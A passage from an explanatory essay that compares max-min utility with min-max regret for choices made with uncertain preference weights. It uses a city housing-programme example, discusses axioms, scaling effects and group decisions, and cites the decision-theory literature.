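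They also derive the rule from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person cannot compare some lotteries with some sure amounts, and chooses the sure amount in those cases. Under some basic conditions, there is exactly one way to complete the person's ranking, and it rates every lottery by its smallest sure equivalent.

The same reasoning leads from dominance to max-min utility. None of the city's programmes dominates another, so dominance doesn't rank them. But each can be compared with invented programmes that score the same on both attributes. A is at least as good at every w as an invented programme scoring 30 on both, but not as one scoring more. If the city chooses the invented programme whenever A isn't at least as good at every w, A must rank level with the one scoring 30. In the same way, C ranks level with one scoring 35. These scores are the worst-case utilities of A and C.

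It's doubtful whether the city should accept this default. The city would have to prefer a programme scoring 31 on both attributes to A, although A is worth more at every w above 1/70. Anyone who finds that preference unreasonable also has grounds to reject max-min utility, at least when the weight set is this wide.

*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) has the model closest to uncertain weights. In its linear version, a person values a bundle of goods by a weighted sum, is unsure of the weights, and uses the lowest total that the possible weights give. Money always has a weight of 1. If a mug might be worth $1 or $2, this person will pay at most $1 to buy one, because it might be worth only $1, and will demand at least $2 to sell one, because it might be worth $2.

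People often ask more for a good they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. If uncertainty about a good's value causes this gap, the gap should be larger for unfamiliar goods and shrink as people learn more about what a good is worth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite strong evidence for both patterns. This evidence supports the model as a description of behaviour but doesn't show that people choose well when they act this way.

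The rule's choice can also depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the person's possible tastes stay the same. Suppose the person in the mug example chooses between $4 and three mugs. If money's weight is fixed at 1, the cash is worth 4 and the mugs at least 3, so the rule selects the cash. If each pair of weights must sum to 1 instead, the possible pairs are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3). The cash is then worth at least about 1.33 and the mugs at least 1.5, so the rule selects the mugs.

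Operations researchers have also applied the rule to utility functions that aren't weighted sums. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) builds a set of plausible functions from a person's choices between lotteries and maximises the lowest expected utility over that set. These functions can be non-additive, so the value of one attribute may depend on the level of another.

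### When the weights belong to different people

The rule means something different when the weight set represents the views of a group. Suppose each member of the city council has a definite w, and together they cover the range from 0 to 1. An option's worst utility is then its value to the member who likes it least, and max-min utility chooses the option for which this value is highest. Every member values B at 45, whereas A is worth only 30 to the member who cares only about fairness. *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations* uses this kind of rule for panels of experts, minimising the worst weighted sum of objectives over a region of weights.

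The argument about pessimism is different for a group, because the members' different values of w all apply at once and some member really does get the lowest utility. For a single decision maker who is unsure of w, only one value is correct, and the worst case may never arise. Further questions may show the members' disagreement more precisely, but they can't remove it.

The rule ignores how many people hold each view. If 99 council members cared only about effectiveness and one cared only about fairness, it would still select B, even though the 99 value A at 100. This prevents a large group from swaying the result by its numbers, as transplant professionals did in the kidney survey's plain average, but it gives the most extreme participants great influence.

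The rule can also reward exaggeration. Suppose the members' true values of w run from 0.3 to 0.5. A guarantees 51, C 47.5 and B 45, so the rule selects A. The member at 0.3 slightly prefers C, by 52.5 to 51. If this member claims a w of 0.2, A's apparent guarantee falls to 44 and the rule selects C. The member gains 1.5 points, while a colleague at 0.5 loses 17.5.

Another objection is that the rule compares one person's utility of 30 with another person's 35 as if they measured the same thing. Making everyone's weights sum to 1 puts the numbers on a common scale, but it doesn't show that the choice matters equally to everyone.

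Some methods do not depend only on the least satisfied person. Dowling, Ruiz-Mercado and Zavala (2016), in *A Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making and Conflict Resolution*, minimise conditional value at risk, which here is the average dissatisfaction among the most dissatisfied share of stakeholders. When that share includes everyone, the method minimises average dissatisfaction, and as the share shrinks, it approaches minimising the dissatisfaction of the least satisfied stakeholder. They apply it to siting a biological waste processing plant, where stakeholders differ over transport, safety, water quality and capital costs.

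### The charge of excessive caution

The most common complaint about max-min utility is that it is too cautious, because it judges an option entirely by the weights least favourable to it, however implausible they are. The usual reply is that the analyst chooses which weights to include, so the guarantee is only as loose as the weight set. Removing weights from the set can raise an option's worst value but never lower it. In the housing example, quite modest information changes the choice:

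| Weight set | A's worst value | B's worst value | C's worst value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w from 0 to 1 | 30 | 45 | 35 | B |
| w from 0.25 to 1 | 47.5 | 45 | 35 | A |
| w from 0 to 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 47.5 | C |
| w from 0.3 to 0.7 | 51 | 45 | 42.5 | A |

In their 2024 paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make a similar reply. They stress that the set reflects the person's own preferences and doesn't contain every possible utility function. They also show that it can express mild pessimism if all the utility functions are moved most of the way towards a central one. For the city, the centre might be w = 0.5, and w might differ from it by up to 0.5γ in either direction. A's worst-case utility is then 65 − 35γ, so the rule selects A when γ is below 4/7 and B when it is above.

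This reply is stronger for their model than for a weight set built from a questionnaire. In their theorems, the set is derived from the person's choices, so it already reflects how cautious the person is. An analyst's set contains all the weights that the answers don't rule out, including weights the person would dismiss if asked. The analyst could shrink the set towards a centre, but would then have to decide which weights to take seriously, and max-min utility doesn't specify how.

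Shrinking the set of weights without evidence can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the analyst assumes that w is at least 0.25 and recommends A, with a guaranteed value of 47.5. If the city's true w is 0.1, A is worth only 37, while B would have been worth 45.

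## Minimising worst-case regret

Under max-min utility, the city would choose programme B, but at w = 1 B scores 55 points less than A. Min-max regret compares options by the largest shortfall of this kind that each could have.

### From pairs of options to a choice

The calculation starts with an option x and one named rival y. The *pairwise max regret* of x against y is the most that y can beat x by, over all weights in the weight set U:

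PMR(x, y) = max over u in U of u·(y − x)

For example, C leads A by 30 − 95w. This lead is largest at w = 0, so A's pairwise max regret against C is 30. A leads C by 95w − 30, which is largest at w = 1, so C's pairwise max regret against A is 65.

The *max regret* of x is the largest of these figures over all the rivals in the recommendation set R:

MR(x) = max over y in R of PMR(x, y)

The rule then selects the option whose max regret is smallest. On the city's figures, that is A:

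| Programme | Against A | Against B | Against C | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 55 | – | 15 | 55 |
| C | 65 | 10 | – | 65 |

The imaginary adversary now picks both the weights and a rival option. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the rival will always be the best option at those weights, since any other would leave a smaller gap between the rival and the chosen option. Weights that make every option poor help the adversary only if they also put the chosen option below the best one.

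Regret depends only on differences between scores, so moving the zero point of an attribute's scale leaves every figure in the table unchanged. But an option's regret can change when other options are added or removed, which is the basis of a long-standing objection to the rule.

### What the figure guarantees

A's max regret of 30 means that the city would lose at most 30 points by choosing A now rather than choosing in full knowledge of its priorities, as long as the scores are right and the true w lies in the weight set. The city would lose the full 30 points only at w = 0, where it cares about nothing but fairness and A scores 30 points less than C. It would lose 20.5 points at w = 0.1 and nothing from w = 6/19 upwards.

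Boutilier and colleagues note that max regret is also an upper bound on the expected loss, whatever the probabilities of the different weights. The bound can be loose. If every w from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the expected loss from choosing A would be only about 4.7 points.

An option with a max regret of zero is optimal for every weight vector that remains possible. A's max regret falls to zero, for instance, once the city says that w is at least 0.5. An option dominates a rival if its pairwise max regret against that rival is negative. When no option dominates the rest, max regret measures how much utility each choice could lose compared with the best alternative.

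Further information can't raise an option's max regret, since a smaller weight set gives the adversary fewer weights to choose from. How much it helps depends on which weights it removes:

| Weight set | A's max regret | B's max regret | C's max regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w from 0 to 1 | 30 | 55 | 65 | A |
| w from 0.25 to 1 | 6.25 | 55 | 65 | A |
| w from 0 to 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 17.5 | C |
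| w from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.5 | 34 | 36.5 | A |

Ruling out the lowest quarter of the range cuts A's max regret by almost four fifths, but ruling out the upper half doesn't reduce it at all, because A's worst case, w = 0, is still possible.

An analyst can use max regret to test whether an option is good enough. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, call an option quasi-optimal if no rival can beat it by more than a chosen tolerance, which means its max regret is within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, none of the city's programmes passes when w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but A passes once w is known to be at least 0.25. Salo and Hämäläinen similarly find the regret rule appealing because it lets people judge whether the possible loss is small enough to stop answering questions.

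### Why the worst case lies at a corner

For a fixed rival y, the gap u·(y − x) is linear in the weights. The regret of x at a given weight vector is the largest of these gaps, or zero if x is the best option. The largest of several linear functions is convex, which means its value at an average of two weight vectors is at most the same average of its values at those two vectors.

Every vector in the weight set is a weighted average of the corners, so a programme's regret at that vector can't exceed the same average of its corner regrets, and therefore can't exceed the highest of them. B's regret, for example, is 15 at w = 0, falls to about 7.1 at w = 6/19, where the best programme changes from C to A, and then rises to 55 at w = 1. Its worst-case regret is therefore 55, and the lower values in between don't affect the rule.

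The analyst therefore needs only to find the best option at each corner and subtract each other option's utility from that of the best. For the city's problem, this means calculating six utilities, for three programmes at two corners. When there are many corners, the analyst needs optimisation methods instead.

Only options that are best at some corner therefore affect the max regret of the others. The extra programme considered earlier, with scores of 65 and 50, is potentially optimal but not best at either corner, so adding it would not change the max regrets of A, B and C. Its own max regret would be 35, and the rule would still select A.

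This argument requires utility to be linear in the weights, but not in the scores. In *RIGA*, Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) apply min-max regret to ordered weighted averages, among other functions. An ordered weighted average attaches weights to ranks instead of attributes, with one weight for an option's lowest score, another for the next lowest, and so on. It can reward balanced options, which a plain weighted sum cannot, and the worst case still lies at a corner.

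### Choosing an option that is never best

Min-max regret selected A in the housing example, and A is the best programme for most values of w. But like max-min utility, the rule can select an option that is never best. Suppose the scores for effectiveness and fairness were 90 and 20 for A, 45 and 45 for B, and 30 and 80 for C:

| Programme | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
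| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 60 |

B now has the smallest max regret, although A or C beats it by at least 10 points at every w. Choosing B guarantees the city some loss but avoids a possible loss of 60. The objection that max-min utility can recommend an option that is never optimal therefore applies to min-max regret too.

If the city can divide its budget, giving half to A and half to C would beat B on both attributes, with scores of 60 and 50, and would lower the max regret to 30.

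Splitting also helps in the original example, where the rule selected A with a max regret of 30. If A's share of the budget is s and C gets the rest, the regret is 30s at w = 0 and 65(1 − s) at w = 1. Raising s increases the first and reduces the second, so max regret is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at s = 13/19, or about 68%, where max regret is about 20.5. The best available utility at each w stays the same, because a mixture is never worth more than the better of its two parts.

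The share of 13/19 is also the fraction of the range of w on which A is the best programme. The two numbers always match when there are two programmes and two attributes, because the gaps at the two ends of the range, here 30 and 65, determine both. The match doesn't mean that the rule treats the values of w as equally likely.

The best split under max-min utility gave A only 5/19 of the budget. That split guarantees 52.1 points of utility, compared with 39.5 for the split that minimises regret, but its regret could reach 47.9 points. Drawing lots is again weaker than splitting. A 13/19 chance of A would limit the expected regret to 20.5 points, but the draw could leave the city with C and a regret of up to 65.

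### Relative regret

A loss of 30 points may seem more serious when the best option is worth 60 than when it is worth 1,000. *Relative regret* allows for this by dividing the loss by the utility of the best option. At w = 0, A falls short of C by 30 points out of 60, so its relative regret is 50%. The largest relative regrets are 50% for A, 55% for B and 65% for C, so choosing the option with the smallest one again selects A.

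These percentages make sense only if the utility scale has a natural zero. Costs and travel times have one, but scores from 0 to 100 usually don't. If the analysts subtracted 20 from every score, the gaps between programmes would stay the same, but the largest relative regrets would become 75% for A, about 69% for B and about 81% for C, so the choice would switch to B.

Relative regret has an advantage when the scale of the weights is arbitrary. Suppose the person who values a mug at $1 to $2 must choose between $4.40 and three mugs. With money's weight fixed at 1, the mugs could fall short by up to 1.4 and the cash by up to 1.6, so min-max regret selects the mugs. If the weights must sum to 1 instead, the mugs could fall short by up to 0.7 and the cash by up to about 0.53, so min-max regret selects the cash. The maximum relative regrets are about 32% for the mugs and 27% for the cash under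 both conventions. Ordinary regret is the better measure when the weights have a meaningful scale but the scores have no natural zero, and relative regret is better when the scale of the weights is arbitrary but the scores have a natural zero.

### Recommending a short list

An adviser can offer a short list instead of a single option if the person can recognise the best option on it. The *setwise regret* of a list, for given weights, is the utility of the best option available minus the utility of the best option on the list. The setwise max regret is the largest setwise regret over the weight set.

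Toffano illustrates this with three options that score (2, 8), (8, 2) and (6, 6) on two attributes. The balanced option is the safest single recommendation, with a max regret of 2 compared with 6 for each of the others. But the best pair consists of the two uneven options, which together have a setwise max regret of 1, while any pair that includes the balanced option has 2. A good list covers different possible tastes, so an adviser can't build one simply by taking the options with the lowest individual regrets.

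The best pair has its largest regret when the weights are equal, where its options are worth 5 each and the balanced option is worth 6. At both corners of the weight set, the pair contains the best option, so its regret is zero. Checking the corners is therefore not enough for a list. The list's value is a maximum of linear functions, and subtracting it can put the largest regret inside the weight set.

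For the city, the pair of A and C has a setwise max regret of zero, because at every w either A or C is best. Offering the pair would help officials who can't state weights but can choose between two concrete programmes, as the Los Angeles officials said they could. It wouldn't help officials who are torn between A and C. Setwise regret suits shopping and other settings where the person makes the final choice from the list. It is also useful for designing questions, because a person's choice from a list reveals something about their weights.

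### From Savage to uncertain preferences

Savage described the rule in 1951 in a review of Wald's book. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), he measures regret in income across the possible states of the world and calls it "loss". Wald had written the rule in terms of income alone, and Savage objected that under that version even free and highly relevant evidence might never change the choice.

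Savage claimed little originality for the change. Wald had treated the typical problem as one where the best available income is zero in every state, and the two versions are the same for such problems. But in conversation, Wald credited Savage with the version based on loss.

Some writers were already calling this loss "regret", but Savage found the word "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that people always discover what they have lost. If the city chose A and never learned that its true w was 0, it would feel no regret, but the loss would still count in the calculation. In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, published a theory of regret as a feeling. It is meant to explain how people choose when they expect to feel regret, whereas min-max regret measures the loss from not knowing the weights.

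Savage did not think anyone could defend the rule for every decision. A person following it would toss a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that car engines of the 1950s type would be obsolete by 1970. Savage expected readers to see at once that betting against obsolescence was sound. The rule seemed acceptable to him mainly when the worst loss from its choice was small compared with the possible losses from other serious candidates. Someone could then answer a rival proposal by saying that "the most I can lose" is this small amount. This defence is fairly weak for the city's full weight set, where A's worst loss is 30 points and the alternatives' are 55 or 65. It's much stronger if w is at least 0.25, because A's worst loss falls to 6.25 points while the others' stay the same.

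Savage also proposed a version for groups whose members agree about utilities but not about probabilities. It minimises the largest loss that any member expects using their own probabilities, and a similar rule works for members with different weights. On a council whose members' values of w cover the whole range, the member who cares only about fairness would lose 30 points under A, while B or C would leave some other member at least 55 points worse off than with their preferred option. Like max-min utility applied to a group, the rule ignores how many people hold each view, and Savage called it "flagrantly undemocratic". By the 1972 edition he had lost faith in the approach altogether and thought that people should use personal probabilities instead. The preface to that edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

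In 2001, two research groups applied the rule to a new problem, incompletely specified preferences. Salo and Hämäläinen included decision rules for incomplete weight information in their PRIME method, and they describe the regret version as minimising the "maximum loss of value". The computer scientists Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) applied minimax regret to unknown trade-off weights in *UCP-Networks*, a paper first presented in 2001. They contrasted it with ISMAUT, the earlier method for imprecise weights, which generally gave no way to decide when no option dominated the rest. Wang and Boutilier, apparently unaware of PRIME, later wrote in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that decision analysts appeared not to have considered the rule for imprecisely known utilities.

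Researchers in robust optimisation were meanwhile applying the same rule to uncertain data. When travel times are uncertain, for instance, the regret of a route is how much longer it takes than the route that turns out to be fastest. The mathematics is very similar, although the unknowns are travel times rather than preferences.

Boutilier and colleagues (2006) gave several reasons for preferring minimax regret to a probability distribution over utility functions. A reasonable distribution is hard to construct for a wide range of users, and calculating with one usually requires approximations, which weakens the theoretical case for it. Bounds on utilities are easier to obtain and to compute with. They also argued that a choice with a good expected value is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. Clients using such software for procurement reportedly wanted a guarantee that they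 were not missing large savings, even if the chance of missing them was low.

The first two reasons are practical and depend on the case, since an adviser with good data on many similar users may be able to build a sensible distribution. The wish for a guarantee is a stronger reason to calculate max regret than to choose by it. An adviser could recommend the option with the highest expected utility and also report its max regret. The client would then know the most they could lose, and could decide whether to accept a lower expected utility to reduce that maximum.

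## Where the two criteria disagree and the case for each

For the city's three programmes, max-min utility selects B and min-max regret selects A. Either choice can change if the city adds a programme that it will not pick, or if the analysts measure an attribute on a different scale.

### Three changes to the housing example

Consider three separate changes to the original problem:

- The city adds programme D, which scores 0 for effectiveness and 100 for fairness.
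- The analysts add 20 points to every fairness score.
- The analysts halve every effectiveness score, while w can still be anything from 0 to 1.

| Version of the problem | Worst utility of A, B, C | Max-min choice | Max regret of A, B, C | Regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30, 45, 35 | B | 30, 55, 65 | A |
| D added | 30, 45, 35 | B | 70, 55, 65 | B |
| 20 points added to fairness | 50, 45, 35 | A | 30, 55, 65 | A |
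| Effectiveness halved | 30, 22.5, 17.5 | A | 30, 27.5, 32.5 | B |

D has a worst-case utility of 0 and a max regret of 100, so neither rule selects it.

Adding D does not change the max-min choice because an option's worst-case utility depends only on its own scores. Regret also depends on the best available option. At w = 0 that option was C, worth 60, and is now D, worth 100, so every other programme's regret at w = 0 rises by 40 points. A's max regret rises from 30 to 70. B's regret at w = 0 rises from 15 to 55, but B already had a regret of 55 at w = 1, so its max regret stays at 55, which is now the smallest.

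Adding 20 points to every programme's fairness score raises its utility by 20(1 − w). This increase cancels when we subtract one utility from another, so regrets don't change. But the increase is 20 points at w = 0, where A's utility is lowest, and zero at w = 1, where C's is lowest. A's guarantee therefore rises to 50. B's utility rises to 65 at w = 0 but is still 45 at w = 1, so its guarantee is now lower than A's.

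Halving the effectiveness scores halves every utility at w = 1, and every gap between utilities there, but changes nothing at w = 0. B's guaranteed utility drops to 22.5, below A's guarantee of 30, so max-min utility switches to A. B's max regret drops to 27.5, below A's max regret of 30, so min-max regret switches to B. The analysts can halve the scores without any change in the programmes, by deciding that 100 should stand for an outcome twice as good as before. Both criteria then choose differently, although the programmes are the same and the city has still said nothing about its priorities.

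### What the axioms allow

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for choosing without probabilities by examining the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate these axioms and extend the results. They describe a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. When the weights are uncertain, each column is a weight vector. The city needs only two columns, w = 0 and w = 1, because both rules have their worst cases at the corners.

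Both rules satisfy six of the axioms:

- *Ordering*: the rule ranks all the options on a list consistently.
- *Symmetry*: the labels of the rows and columns don't matter.
- *Domination*: an option that is better in every column ranks higher.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change in the entries doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- *Column duplication*: repeating a column doesn't matter.
- *Convexity*: an even mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either.

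Under max-min utility, adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Min-max regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can change the order only if it is the single best option in some column. D is the single best programme at w = 0, so this condition allows it to reverse the order of A and B. A programme scoring no more than 100 for effectiveness and 60 for fairness could not reverse that order.

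The two criteria also differ on *column linearity*, an axiom in Milnor's system which says that adding the same amount to every entry in a column doesn't change the ranking of the options. The 20 extra points for fairness are such an addition to the column for w = 0. Min-max regret satisfies the axiom, but max-min utility violates it.

Puppe and Schlag replace column linearity with the independence axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, mixing every option on the list with one common option preserves their order. If the city commits half its budget to C, for instance, all the regrets halve and the order stays A, B, C. Max-min utility reverses its order of A and C in this case, as shown earlier, and satisfies only certainty-independence.

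Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules satisfying the six shared axioms, only max-min utility also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and certainty-independence, and only min-max regret also satisfies the weaker condition on new options and full independence. No rule can combine the six axioms with both of the stronger conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives and full independence, because it would have to be both max-min utility and min-max regret, which can select different options.

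Anyone who wants both stronger conditions has to give up one of the six. Averaging gives up column duplication. If we average each programme's utility over w = 0 and w = 1, A gets 65 and C gets 47.5. If we list w = 0 three times and w = 1 once, A gets 47.5 and C gets 53.75. *Games Against Nature* (TU Delft lecture slides, 2010) treats independence of irrelevant alternatives as particularly important, column linearity as less so and column duplication as unimportant, and therefore favours averaging. This is reasonable when the columns are distinct cases that deserve equal attention. Here, however, an analyst chooses which weights to list, and there seems to be little reason to give a view more weight because it is listed more than once.

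Later work is more favourable to regret's dependence on the list of options. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) brings several axiom systems for regret into one framework and treats failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. The housing example supports this interpretation. If the city knew w, adding D would change the regrets of A, B and C by the same amount and could not change their order. Adding D reverses the order of A and B only because more than one w is possible.

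Takashi Hayashi's 2006 model, which Puppe and Schlag describe, lets the degree of caution vary. A person considers a set of probability distributions over the states and minimises the largest expected regret. This is ordinary min-max regret if the set contains every distribution, and expected utility maximisation if it contains only one. If D is on the list and the city treats w = 0 and w = 1 as the only two cases, B's regret is 55 in both, while A's expected regret is 70 times the probability of w = 0. The city chooses A again once it is sure that the probability of w = 1 is above 3/14, or about 21%.

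### Why both rules need a common scale

Max-min utility compares levels of utility at different weight vectors, such as A's 30 at w = 0 with C's 35 at w = 1, while min-max regret compares differences in utility, such as A's loss of 30 at w = 0 with B's loss of 55 at w = 1. Adding a separate constant to all the options' utilities at each weight vector can therefore change the max-min choice but not the min-max regret choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes neither choice. Either choice can change if the multiplier varies from one weight vector to another, as it does when the effectiveness scores are halved.

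The axioms do not state this requirement explicitly. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm that may face a recession or a boom, where every possible payoff in the boom exceeds every possible payoff in the recession. A rule that ignores the recession and maximises the lowest payoff across the boom states then satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for the maximin rule. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares results across states, and it has no effect unless some payoffs are possible in both. They find the same problem with min-max regret, which is surprising because that rule seems to use only payoff differences within a state.

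When the weights are uncertain, the overlap means little. Fairness and effectiveness scores overlap only because the analysts chose to score both from 0 to 100. Under symmetry, a loss of 30 points of fairness then counts as less serious than a loss of 55 points of effectiveness, which is the kind of judgement the city declined to make.

The size of the units can determine the choice completely. Suppose the analysts multiply the effectiveness scores by some factor and leave fairness alone:

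| Factor applied to effectiveness | Max-min choice | Regret choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | A | C |
| 0.23 to 0.55 | A | B |
| 0.55 to 0.67 | A | A |
| 0.67 to 1.29 | B | A |
| Above 1.29 | C | A |

Each rule can select any of the three programmes, depending on the factor that multiplies the effectiveness scores. As the factor grows, the gaps in effectiveness widen, so min-max regret shifts towards A, the most effective programme. Max-min utility shifts towards C, the fairest, because effectiveness scores rise until every programme's lowest score is its fairness score.

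Wilson analyses this problem for regret in *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* (2023). In one example, a user compares two versions of a product. The first scores 20 for reputation and earns €2 profit per unit, and the second scores 44 and earns €1. One earlier comparison by the user limits the possible weights. With profit in euros, the max regrets are 4 for the first version and 1 for the second, so the second looks better. With profit in cents, they are about 19 and 100, so the first looks better.

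In Wilson's analysis, dividing each attribute's scores by a scale factor has the same effect as keeping the scores and dividing the regret at each corner of the weight set. If σ is the vector of scale factors and w is here the whole weight vector at a corner, the new max regret is

max over corners w of ( regret at w ÷ w·σ )

Halving effectiveness means σ = (2, 1). The divisor is 2 at the corner where effectiveness has all the weight and 1 at the other corner, which gives the figures in the first table.

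An analyst who standardises the scales still has to choose how to do it. Wilson points out that the analyst can give every attribute the same range or the same standard deviation, keep or drop outliers, and use current or historical data. Wilson concludes that the foundations of max regret are "weaker than might have been assumed".

Information about the weights limits the effect of rescaling. Wilson proves that rescaling can change the ratio of any two options' max regrets by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio between any attribute's highest and lowest possible weights. If w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, that factor is 7/3. A's max regret is then 1.5, B's is 34, more than 22 times as large, and C's is larger still. No change of scale can therefore stop the rule from selecting A, provided the analysts also convert the city's statements into the new units. When a weight can be zero, there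 may be no such limit. On the city's full range, a suitable scale can make any programme's max regret arbitrarily many times larger than the smallest one.

Wilson's remedy is to calculate each option's lowest and highest max regret over a range of reasonable scales. Suppose the analysts keep the fairness scores fixed and think it reasonable to multiply the effectiveness scores by any factor from 0.5 to 1. A's max regret is always 30, while B's ranges from 27.5 to 55 and C's from 32.5 to 65. A then looks like the safer choice, although B is slightly better when the factor is 0.5. Someone still has to decide which scales are reasonable, but people may find this easier than stating weights. Swing weighting, in which people compare the actual ranges of two attributes, achieves something similar.

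### How much caution is reasonable

The case for max-min utility is strongest when falling below some level does serious harm. The TU Delft slides recommend it to people in charge of health, security or safety. A guaranteed minimum is valuable to them if the utility scale has a meaningful floor, such as a legal standard.

It's less clear that an unfavourable weight vector is harmful in this sense. A's utility of 30 at w = 0 means only that A scores 30 for fairness and that the city might care about nothing else. That doesn't necessarily leave anyone in a desperate position. The figure also becomes 50 if the analysts lower the zero point, and a rule meant to protect people from bad results should not depend on that choice.

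Max-min utility can also fail to distinguish between very different options. In an example from Puppe and Schlag, a firm must set a whole-number price from 0 to 4 without knowing what its competitor will charge. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the only customer will pay up to 4. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all have a worst-case profit of zero, so max-min utility ranks them equally. Min-max regret selects a price of 3, whose profit is always within 0.5 of the highest the firm could have earned.

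Min-max regret is also cautious. With D on the list, it selects B, although at every w, A or D beats B. Boutilier and colleagues report the usual Bayesian criticism, that the decision maker should form a subjective assessment of the possibilities instead. They reply that concerns about pessimism are largely unfounded when the adviser can ask questions, because a fairly small number of answers often brings max regret close to zero. This reply doesn't help someone who has to choose now with a wide weight set.

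### Should the list of options matter?

An official who prefers B to A could get B selected under min-max regret by proposing D, without expecting anyone to adopt D. The choice can also depend on the order in which a committee works. D has the highest max regret of the four programmes. If the committee drops it for that reason and then recalculates, the choice moves from B back to A.

A defender of the rule can say that D is relevant. Once D is available, a city that cares only about fairness loses 70 points instead of 30 by choosing A. Regret measures how far a choice falls short of what was possible, so it ought to change when more becomes possible. This defence works only if the city could carry out D. A committee that uses the rule should therefore settle which programmes are feasible before calculating anything, and should not remove feasible ones along the way.

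The scope for manipulation is also limited. A new programme with no effectiveness would need a fairness score above 85 to move the choice from A to B, whereas the highest fairness score among the existing programmes is 60. An analyst can report such thresholds to show officials how much the choice depends on an extreme proposal.

Max-min utility avoids this problem only if the scales stay fixed. Suppose the analysts give 0 to the worst programme on each attribute and 100 to the best. A then scores 100 for effectiveness and 0 for fairness, B about 15 and 50, and C 0 and 100. Both rules select B. When D joins the list, the analysts have to rescale, and the scores become 100 and 0 for A, 45 and about 21 for B, 35 and about 43 for C, and 0 and 100 for D. Both rules now select C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore a much weaker advantage for max-min utility when the scores depend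 on the list.

### What a recommender can answer for

If an official asks why the recommendation wasn't C, an adviser who recommended A can state the most that C could have gained over A. An adviser who recommended B can only cite B's guaranteed 45 points, which is a poor answer if the city later finds that it values effectiveness alone.

The TU Delft slides therefore recommend the regret rule to elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and say that policy analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, often use it. This argument suits uncertain preferences better than uncertain events, because a client can often blame an adviser for not asking about priorities but can't reasonably blame the adviser for events such as bad weather.

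However, a fair critic would judge the decision by what the city could have known, and might think that w = 0 was never plausible. The adviser would then have to explain why such an implausible weight determined A's max regret. Max-min utility may also offer the right guarantee when the city has made a promise, for example that no group will receive less than a certain level of service. A group that falls below that level has a complaint even if no other programme would have served it better.

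### Average weights and probabilities

Under the main alternative, expected utility, an option's value is simply its utility at the average weights, because utility is linear in the weights:

E[w·x] = E[w]·x

So only the mean of the distribution matters for an immediate choice. The city should choose A if the mean w is above 6/19 and C if it is below. No distribution makes B the best choice, so anyone who selects B under max-min utility has to reject expected utility. Needing only the mean also reduces the work that Salo and Hämäläinen expected a full distribution to require. But the mean is a single weight vector, which is what the city could not supply.

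When people can only rank the attributes, analysts often average the corners of the weight set, as described earlier. The results are known as *rank-order-centroid weights*. With n attributes, the weight of the attribute in position j is

(1/n)(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

For two attributes, the centroid weights are 0.75 and 0.25. These are the mean weights if every weight vector that fits the ranking is equally likely, so under that assumption no other rule has a higher expected utility. If the city ranks fairness first, w is between 0 and 0.5 and the centroid is w = 0.25. The centroid selects C, as do max-min utility and min-max regret. C's expected loss is then about 3.2 points, against 9.5 for A and 12.0 for B.

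When a simulation compares decision rules, the result depends on how it draws the weights and what it measures. If it draws the "true" weights evenly from the set that fits a ranking and measures the average loss, the centroid weights must do best, apart from chance variation. Real people's weights may be distributed differently. For the city's full range of w, an even distribution gives B, the max-min choice, an expected loss of 24.7 points, 20 more than A's, but a simulation that measured guaranteed utility would favour B.

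Average weights pass two of the tests in the first table. Adding D does not change the order of A, B and C, and extra points for fairness raise all their values equally. Using probabilities to average the weights still requires a common scale, because w = 0.5 represents a different trade-off when the units change. For example, the choice at w = 0.5 moves from A to C if the analysts multiply the effectiveness scores by less than 0.46.

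*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, calculates the share of possible weights for which each option is best. With an even distribution over w, A's share is the 68% found earlier, and C has the rest. Choosing the option with the largest share maximises the chance of picking the best one, but ignores how much worse that option is when another is best. Adding D to the list changes the shares to about 59% for A, 41% for D and nothing for C, although C's scores haven't changed. Halving the effectiveness scores in the original problem cuts A's share from 68% to 52%. The shares are probably more useful for describing how the choice depends on the weights than for making it.

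Some methods combine probabilities with worst cases. Halpern and Leung, in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and assign each one a significance number, so that expected regret under a doubtful distribution counts for less. For the city, a similar method could reduce the influence of w = 0 without excluding it, but someone would have to supply the significance numbers.

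### How far apart the rules are in practice

Each of these rules does best by its own measure, so it is useful to compare how badly each does by another rule's measure. In the housing example, choosing B instead of A raises guaranteed utility by 15 points but also raises maximum regret by 25.

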